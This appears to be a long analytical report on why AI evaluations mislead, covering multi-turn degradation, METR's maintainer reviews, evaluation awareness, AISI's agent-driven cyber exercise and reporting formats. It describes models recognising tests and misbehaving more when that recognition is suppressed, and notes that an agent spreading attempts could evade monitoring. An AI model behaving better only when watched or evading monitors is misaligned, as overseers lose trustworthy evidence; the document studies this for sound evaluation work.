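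RAND then replaced the human participants with Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that can run commands itself, and gave it the same challenges. RAND reported in June 2026 that the agents, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. In the trial, people had failed at some of the same challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

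Anyone who took the trial to show the limit of what novices could do with AI would have been wrong within months. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does show that including a person doesn't always make a test more realistic. A person who has to carry out a chatbot's advice step by step can limit what the chatbot accomplishes, and a novice using Claude Code no longer has to carry out those steps.

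The agents' times and costs also need a caution, because in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. The second model therefore took less time than it would have needed for a fresh target. RAND treats this reuse as a warning about systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack.

### One complete instruction

People often tell a chatbot what they want bit by bit, whereas a benchmark usually gives it all the instructions at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the same tasks both ways in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

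In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the conversational version, a simulated user asks how long he will take and then supplies the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

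The researchers split 600 instructions in this way, covering six kinds of task, and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Another language model played the user. Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived gradually, and the average score fell by 39%. The loss varied widely between tasks, as the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate:

| Task | Whole instruction at once | Spread over a conversation |
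|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97 | 68 |
| Writing database queries | 97 | 44 |
| Calling software tools | 98 | 36 |
| Solving maths problems | 90 | 64 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 55 | 46 |
| Summarising documents | 31 | 25 |

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so Laban and colleagues ran a control in which the model received all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores in the control averaged 95% of the original scores, so the rewording accounts for only a small part of the loss.

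The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model to separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. A model's near-best score on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its runs) fell by 16% on average, and the gap between its near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. They tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

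Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions and 59 in conversation. It scored 65 when the user repeated all the earlier facts in every message, and 77 when a final message restated everything. However, a real user seldom knows in advance which message will be the last.

Laban and colleagues believe they underestimated the problem, because their simulated user always supplied enough information in the end and rarely went off topic. They also scored tasks with a right answer generously, counting a conversation as a success if any attempt was correct. They concede that revealing a single fact per message can seem unrealistic and adversarial, but in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading the information over just two messages was enough to make the models unreliable.

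Later experiments also found the effect, but its size varied. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% in its starting models, and says further training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. A correction measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

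The loss was smaller in systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten language models, with seven search methods and without search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations based on 750 questions. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. Some of the loss occurred before the language model wrote anything, because the user's new wording led the search to different documents.

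The search method that scored best on complete questions also lost the most points in conversation, and Handa and Azad conclude that single-question tests don't predict how robust a method is. But in their figures, that method still scored highest when each method searched with the whole conversation. Someone choosing a search method by the single-question test would still have picked the best one in this case, but would have expected it to do better than it did.

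None of these experiments measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they can't supply the missing figure for the laboratory that sent 1,000 harmful requests as single messages. They do suggest that a test of dangerous skills with complete instructions would overstate what a confused user could get from a model, but much less so for an attacker who knows exactly what to ask for.

### Success as an automated check defines it

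Programming benchmarks usually score a system by running its code against a set of tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, the tests come from the developers who originally fixed each problem. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also look for documentation and readable code that fits the rest of the project.

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, they judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one didn't implement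 the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a typical task had taken the original developer.

Four submissions are too few to estimate the acceptance rate well. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, zero acceptable submissions out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), supports this. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

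With the human baseline taken into account, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the baseline, the difference would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of that gap reflected how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Anyone who replaces an automated check with human judgement needs a similar baseline.

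Many of the rejections were for poor style, but the maintainers also found code that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else. Automated tests can also reject good code. METR checked 31 failed submissions, covering 27 problems, and found valid code for only one of those problems. In this sample, the automated check's errors mostly overstated success.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises code after a reviewer comments on it, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the faults in style. The review favoured the agents in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

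The automated score can support a claim about how often an agent passes the tests, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many real problems the agent will solve unaided. It can also mislead people comparing agents, since GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. METR found some evidence that automated scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance of the code, but the evidence was much weaker when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

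### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it can tell, as a person might behave better in front of an inspector, the test may not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the same distinction in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They built a simple classifier from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and then tried the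 classifier on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark.

At the best point in each network, the classifier had an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, given one real conversation and one benchmark question, it would tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may have partly relied on style, since benchmark questions are also written differently from ordinary messages.

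At least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention being tested, and whether an answer did was barely related to the classifier's score for that prompt. Testers who search a model's written reasoning for suspicion could therefore miss most of it.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits that it was being tested, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

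It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. The most worrying evidence concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marius Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that had become more prominent during alignment training. When they suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked much less about being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that an ordinary test understates how often the model would misbehave in use. However, the suppression may have affected the model in other ways, so reduced suspicion might not explain all of the change in its behaviour.

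Other experiments edit the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares answers that follow a sentence about being tested with answers regenerated without that sentence. Models refused 3.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about a safety test. After a sentence about a capability test, the increase was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison includes only answers in which the model did not mention the test again, which may have affected the result.

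Effects like these are modest, and some experiments find even less. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes a study of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks that inserted such thoughts where absent and removed them where present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews research of this kind and reports that the effect on answers in open-weight reasoning models is small at most. It also cites work in which making models more or less aware of a test changed behaviour in different directions in different models.

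Even if editing a model's written thoughts has little effect on its behaviour, recognising a test without saying so could still have a large effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that how well a model detects a test is only weakly related to how much it changes its behaviour, although the detailed analysis of behaviour covers only one model. A high score for recognising tests is therefore not enough to show that a model's test results are misleading, nor is a low rate of mentioning tests enough to show that they can be trusted.

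The direction of the error also depends on what the test measures. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, a test of misconduct will make it look safer than it is. If it refuses more tasks under those conditions, a test of hacking skill will understate its ability. Either error would make a developer too confident that the model is safe.

Testers have also wrongly assumed that a test environment keeps an agent's actions from reaching the outside world, as in AISI's July 2026 incident.

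### Tests with the missing conditions restored

AISI's exercise on a copy of its own cloud research platform included working detection systems, which its first cyber ranges lacked. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers and security staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in this staging copy, a separate installation for testing changes before they reach users. They assumed an attacker who wanted to reach other people's data, gain extra permissions or steal credentials.

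In one of the three methods tried, a model reviewed the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or couldn't be exploited. AISI found that it took more human time than the other methods because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. A test that counted the model's reports as successes would have overstated its skill, much as automated tests did for programming agents.

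In the other two methods, an agent worked on the running platform, by itself or with a security researcher who approved each action. Both methods revealed the same hidden weakness in how the platform separates its users. One model found the five-step attack for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

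AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment. These detections are more informative than a success on an undefended range, but AISI had set the agents to reach data and credentials, and staying hidden was not one of their goals. An agent trying to avoid attention might have made fewer attempts or spread them over several days, so the exercise could overstate how well the monitoring would work against one.

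The staging copy also had no live users and no real data. Unusual traffic may stand out more on a quiet system than on one where hundreds of people are working, which would again make the monitoring look better than it is. But an agent on the live platform might find passwords and documents that people had left accessible, and use them to get further. The exercise also didn't test what happens after an alert, when a security team might cut off the attacker's access. RAND's proposal to include active defenders would add that response, but the result would then depend on the defenders' skill, and RAND warns that such tests cost much more to build.

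In METR's experiment, maintainers reviewed old problems without the automated checks they normally rely on, and could not send code back for improvement. *ChatBench* included real people, but such studies are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so Chang and colleagues trained a language model on their participants' conversations to stand in for a user. Training improved the correlation between its results and those of real users by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not seen. But this simulated user learned from people who were answering exam questions for a small reward, so it might behave quite unlike someone who is frightened or in a hurry.

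A model's recognition that it is being tested may be the hardest condition to fix, because a more realistic setting isn't always enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that implausible tasks, rather than unrealistic scenarios, gave tests away to the models. If so, a model given a task that no employer would assign can still suspect a test, even in a perfect copy of a company's network. Tests that continue real users' conversations, like those Williams and colleagues ran at OpenAI, avoid this problem because the requests came from real people.

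AISI ran the exercise on its real platform, but it told the autonomous agent to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. The exercise therefore tested the agent's capability to reach that information, not its propensity to try without being told.

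## Why readers take silence for absence

Suppose a laboratory reports how well an AI agent did at reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, but never mentions whether the agent hid its activity. Many readers will assume it didn't. Some will reason that the laboratory would have mentioned any concealment. Others won't think of concealment at all. A warning that the tests were incomplete should stop the first group from reasoning this way, but it may do little for the second.

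### What a helpful author would have said

The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, so they take more from a remark than its literal meaning. Grice called the extra meaning an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher praises only the student's English and regular attendance, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

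The reader assumes that the teacher knows how good the student is, that the student's ability is relevant to the job, and that nothing prevents the teacher from praising it. If the teacher had only ever taught him French, the reader could infer nothing from the letter about his ability in philosophy.

Readers who take silence for absence in an evaluation report assume that the testers knew whether the system would behave a certain way, and this assumption is often false. Testers who ran an agent on an unmonitored network don't know whether it would hide from a monitor, so readers can't infer anything about concealment from a report that doesn't mention it.

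Authors and readers may differ about what is relevant. A laboratory comparing two agents might leave out a fault they share, although a hospital would want to know about it before buying either. Authors may also keep quiet about a danger because they know it is real. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, would let developers withhold a justification that might alert attackers to a new method.

Sometimes all three premises hold. If testers say they read every transcript and listed every kind of misbehaviour they found, and concealment is not on the list, a reader can conclude that they saw none in those runs. As with any test that finds nothing, the strength of this evidence against concealment in general depends on whether the testers would have noticed it.

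### Databases that treat a missing entry as "no"

A program that answers questions from a database needs an explicit rule for facts that nobody entered. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines two such rules. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a basic statement as false if it can't derive it from the database. Under the open-world assumption, it treats the statement as unknown. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a closed-world program answers that the flight doesn't connect them.

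Reiter also imagines a school with four teachers and three students, which makes 12 possible pairs. The database contains the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Two of the teachers teach student B, so when someone asks who does not teach B, a closed-world program returns the other two. An open-world program returns nobody, because no entry states that those two don't teach B. It could answer only if someone entered the missing negative facts, of which there are eight across the school. In most databases, negative facts would far outnumber positive ones.

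The closed-world rule saves all this work, but as Reiter notes, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge about its flights because it decides which ones to run, but nobody has it about the behaviour of an AI agent. Imielinski (1999), in a review also titled *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the two rules equally reasonable. That is true in general, but the right choice for a particular set of records depends on whether they are complete.

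An evaluation report usually has a complete list of the tasks the testers ran, but its list of observed behaviours is not a complete record of what the agent does. If the task list includes no concealment task, readers can conclude that the testers didn't run one. Readers who conclude that the agent doesn't conceal itself are wrongly applying the closed-world rule, which treats anything unlisted as false, to the list of behaviours.

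The rule can even produce a contradiction. Suppose the testers write that the agent entered a server either with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and that they couldn't tell which. A closed-world reader can't derive either claim from that sentence, so they would count both as false and contradict the report. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose entries never leave open which of several things is true. Reports on AI systems often leave that open, as AISI's did about why an open-weight model stalled on The Last Ones.

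### A car that won't start

Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems such as nuclear reactors draw fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how a fault tree's structure affects people's judgements, using the example of a car that won't start. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the effect of removing some of the branches.

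One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes of a car failing to start and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named causes missing. The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and divide them among the categories. Every group read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

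Students who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The table gives each group's average answers as percentages of delays.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
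| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, with full allowance for missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition and mischief for 39% of delays. When those branches were left out, the share given to "all other problems" rose by only 6 points. The other short tree left out branches that had accounted for 53% of delays, and the share for "all other problems" rose by 15 points. In both cases, students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed.

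A second study had the same result and also found that people who saw a short tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If readers of AI evaluations behave similarly, a shorter list of dangers could distort their view of which dangers matter most and also make them think a system is safer overall.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were, but their figures show the mechanics doing a little better. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 38% of delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When those branches were removed, the share attributed to "all other problems" rose from 6% to 21.5%. That was about 40% of the increase needed to account for the missing branches, compared with 16%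 for the students. With only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, this difference is uncertain, but later work is consistent with it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compares experts with laymen, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

Slovic and colleagues judged the short trees against the full one, not against a record of real breakdowns. The groups' answers were inconsistent with one another, but this doesn't show that the full-tree answers were correct.

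### Whether readers were reasoning about the author

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for these results. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who sees no ignition branch may not think of the ignition. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who can't find a branch for the starter motor might count it under the battery, since both are electrical, and then has good reason to give the battery a higher estimate than before. The third is credibility. People may expect a proper fault tree to include every important cause, and so conclude that whatever is missing is rare.

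The credibility explanation is essentially Grice's. To test it, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. They also observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. They found support for the availability and ambiguity explanations. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but those expectations caused none of the underestimation of "all other problems".

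This suggests that the reasoning Grice describes is real but is not the main reason people overlook missing branches. Readers may trust a government institute's report more than a diagram in a psychology experiment, so credibility could still matter more for AI evaluations.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in 2005. They suggested that people first divide the total evenly among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little. An even split gives each of seven categories 14% and each of four categories 25%, so "all other problems" would start 1.75 times higher on a short tree. It was actually 1.8 times higher on one short tree and 2.9 times higher on the other. If Fox and Clemen are right, the number of rows in a table of results could affect how seriously readers take each danger, even if they know the table is incomplete.

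People also seem to overlook causes of death that newspapers rarely cover. Slovic and colleagues report research in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from various causes. Researchers also counted the deaths reported by two newspapers, in Oregon and Massachusetts, in alternate months of one year. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year and homicide about 19,000. Together, the newspapers reported one death from diabetes and 486 from homicide. Participants estimated about 1,500 deaths from diabetes and 5,600 from homicide, so they thought the rarer cause was almost four times as common. People's views could instead influence the coverage, since newspapers may print what people already consider important.

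Consumer researchers, including Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, use the term "omission neglect" for insensitivity to missing information. They have found that people are more likely to notice what a product description leaves out if they know that type of product well or can compare the description with a fuller one of another product. Similarly, a reader comparing two evaluation reports might notice that only one covers concealment.

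### How scope gets lost in retelling

Even if the authors state the scope of a result carefully, people who pass the result on may leave the scope out. They often restate the result as a generic, a sentence about a category that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. For example, "Children like sweets" could mean that some, most or all of them do. Similarly, a reader of the press officer's "the agent does not conceal itself" can't tell whether it describes 20 runs or every run.

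Scientists do this in their own papers. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found that 89% made at least one generic claim in the title, highlights or abstract. In later experiments, readers judged the same results to be more important and more widely applicable when they were stated in generic language rather than more specific language.

Many people now get summaries from chatbots. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether chatbots broaden scientific conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action.

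According to one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat each day than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which turns a null result from one trial into a claim about coffee in general. In another case, researchers found that either of two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease, and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

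The next table covers 100 medical abstracts and shows the percentage of texts with a broad conclusion. For the right-hand column, the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

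Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they haven't tested this. The models rarely made the opposite error of narrowing a conclusion. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed those of only three.

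Peters and Chin-Yee put LLaMA 3.3's tendency to draw broad conclusions at 39 times that of the original abstracts, but this number compares odds. The percentages, 89% and 20%, differ by a factor of about four and a half. They also recommend Claude models because the models' summaries "did not significantly differ" from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a broad conclusion for 40% of the medical abstracts, twice the rate of the originals and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which they did count as a significant increase. Concluding that Claude 3.7 doesn't broaden claims would mistake a non-significant difference for no difference.

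Their method also counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening, though many readers wouldn't notice it. They didn't check whether the broader claims were true. Still, summaries of the medical articles written by experts for doctors were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts'.

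The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also used papers from science and medicine, not reports on AI systems. Before publishing a report, a laboratory could run the same test on it by asking several current chatbots for a summary and checking which conditions appear in the summaries.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

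In Grice's account, a speaker can cancel an implicature. The teacher could add "I have never read any of his philosophy", and the reader would no longer conclude that the student is bad at it. "We did not test for concealment" should work the same way, because the reader learns that the authors don't know. But people who evaluate AI systems have complained that readers treat a clean result as evidence of safety even when a report warns them not to.

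The car experiment gives some reason to believe them. Its instructions included a disclaimer, but students still moved too little to "all other problems". Every group saw the same disclaimer, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

The experiment also provides indirect evidence about wording. Students gave the starting system, the ignition and mischief far more weight when the tree listed them by name than when it left them under "all other problems". By analogy, "We did not test whether the agent hides its activity or tricks employees into revealing passwords" should have more effect than "Our tests are not exhaustive". If readers overlook omissions mainly because they don't think of them, only the first statement gives them the information they lack.

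People often keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang compared general and specific warnings about this in experiments. A specific warning that described the effect in detail reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A general reminder that the media don't always check their facts worked less well. This result supports specific wording in an evaluation only by analogy, because readers of the warnings had to discount something they had read, while readers of an evaluation have to allow for something they haven't.

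Naming an omitted danger can also make readers overestimate it. Slovic and colleagues warn that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite the scientists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. People at first praised the scientists for being responsible, but soon forgot in the debate that the dangers were hypothetical. An author who writes that nobody tested whether an agent copies itself to other computers could cause similar alarm, and should also say whether there is any evidence that it does.

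Another weakness of a specific disclaimer is that readers may apply the closed-world rule to it. If the authors list three behaviours they didn't test, a reader may assume they tested everything else. The authors can add that the list is incomplete, but the students in the car experiment had read a similar warning.

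## How omissions are written into reports

Several groups have published formats for reporting on AI systems. Most of them require authors to describe what they tested, but few help a reader tell whether testers looked for a behaviour and did not see it or never tested for it.

### What each format requires

The oldest of these formats is the model card, a short document that accompanies a machine learning model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, when a typical model did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Authors list out-of-scope uses, and in a final section on caveats they can say whether the test data left out any relevant group of people. This works well for a smile detector, because its authors can check their photographs against a list of age groups and skin types, but nobody has a similar list of everything a chatbot might do.

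*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting formal evaluations. Evaluators describe who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the organisation under test chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and say what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Assumptions and limitations have separate headings, so readers can distinguish what the evaluators took for granted from what they couldn't establish. But no heading is reserved for behaviours the evaluators never tested.

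Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, offer an Evaluation Card with four items. One of them is the question "Which factors are averaged over or held fixed?" Their equation for a model's score on question *i* shows why this matters:

*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + *εᵢ*

Here *θ* is the model's underlying performance on the question, *s* is the effect of the wording, *r* is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, *g* is the effect of context such as earlier messages, and *ε* is random error. If testers try many natural wordings of each question, the wording effects should roughly cancel out in the average. But if every prompt opens a new conversation, the context never changes, so its effect is part of every score and the testers can't separate it from *θ*.

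An author who answers Jo and Wilson's question has to list the conditions that never varied. The card is less useful for omitted behaviours, because someone who tested only for hacking could answer all its questions without mentioning that nobody had tested for concealment.

The most detailed of these formats is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reports on chemical and biological dangers that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks. Under one criterion, a developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would show this and say whether it chose them before running the test.

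Of the formats discussed here, STREAM requires the most detail about how strong the evidence from a null result is. In its example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, because science students with no special training score 60% and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of that skill. STREAM has separate criteria for elicitation.

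Only one of these formats has an explicit label for what nobody has tested. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, have experts write down in advance every criterion that a system should meet. Evaluators then record each result as a pass, a fail or "cannot be determined", and a criterion with no result is "not-yet-tested". They report the pass rate separately from coverage, which is the share of the criteria that have a result. Experts give each criterion *a* a weight *w*(*a*) according to how much harm a failure could do, so coverage is

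*C* = (sum of *w*(*a*) over criteria with a result) / (sum of *w*(*a*) over all applicable criteria)

Their example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Suppose it should ask about a person's vaccination status before giving advice (weight 3), explain how measles spreads (weight 1) and decline questions about other diseases (weight 1). The weights are invented. If the evaluators test only the last two criteria and the chatbot passes both, its pass rate is 100%, but the test's coverage is 2/5, or 40%. A reader who saw only the pass rate wouldn't know that nobody had tested the most important criterion.

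| Format | What authors must say about omissions | Does it separate "not tested" from "tested and not observed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Uses that are out of scope, and groups missing from the test data | Partly, for groups of people |
| Audit card | Scope, assumptions, limitations and when the findings expire | Not under separate headings |
| Evaluation Card | Conditions that the testers held fixed | For conditions, but not for behaviours |
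| STREAM | What a score can rule out, and major differences from the real danger | It covers the strength of a null result, but requires no list of untested behaviours |
| Hollek and colleagues' method | Which criteria have no result yet | Yes, for the criteria on the list |

A coverage figure can also mislead. It is the share of the experts' criteria that were covered, so a danger missing from their list doesn't lower it. A criterion counts as covered after a single test message, even if the result is "cannot be determined". Evaluators have to record whether the evidence was sufficient, but a reader who sees only "coverage: 100%" won't know whether it was. Hollek and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical evaluation, which doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

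### Official texts

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most powerful models to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This second requirement is useful for identifying omissions, because a developer that tested a model only with single messages would have to consider what happens when users send several. Developers give the AI Office the full report but publish at most a summary.

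The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft says that it "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A comment from Princeton University, *NIST benchmark reliability*, quotes this sentence and urges NIST to widen the scope, arguing that accuracy is not a sufficient objective. Because the draft stated its scope, readers who disagreed with the omission had a specific sentence to object to.

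The NIST centre behind the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, about how to evaluate the uplift people get from AI (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring advanced AI, lists what its best-practice document leaves out: how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, adversarial testing of safeguards, and evaluations of agents. It explains that reliability, scaffolding and the isolated test environment raise extra problems for agent evaluations, and it names other documents that deal with them. A reader who needs to test an agent therefore learns that this guidance is incomplete and where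 to find more.

### What developers report in practice

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most authors had described how they trained the model. They most often left blank the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

Large developers and specialist testers do better. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports that companies, government institutes and independent testers released on advanced systems between 2023 and 2025.

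| Information | Reports that include it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| The evaluators' access and resources | 7 |
| When the findings would go out of date | 0 |

Ten of those 18 reports discuss limitations only minimally, and no report states its assumptions comprehensively, according to Staufer and colleagues' scores. They give the example of OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which mentions that the tests excluded classified information but not that the testing procedures had substantial weaknesses. No report states the conditions under which its results would expire, which matters because a newer checkpoint can make a result out of date within weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview.

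Authors often have no rule to follow on reporting omissions. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks. By their scores, only ten require or recommend that authors state limitations, and seven that they state assumptions. The EU's rules, which they scored using the third draft of the code, were among the few that covered everything on the audit card.

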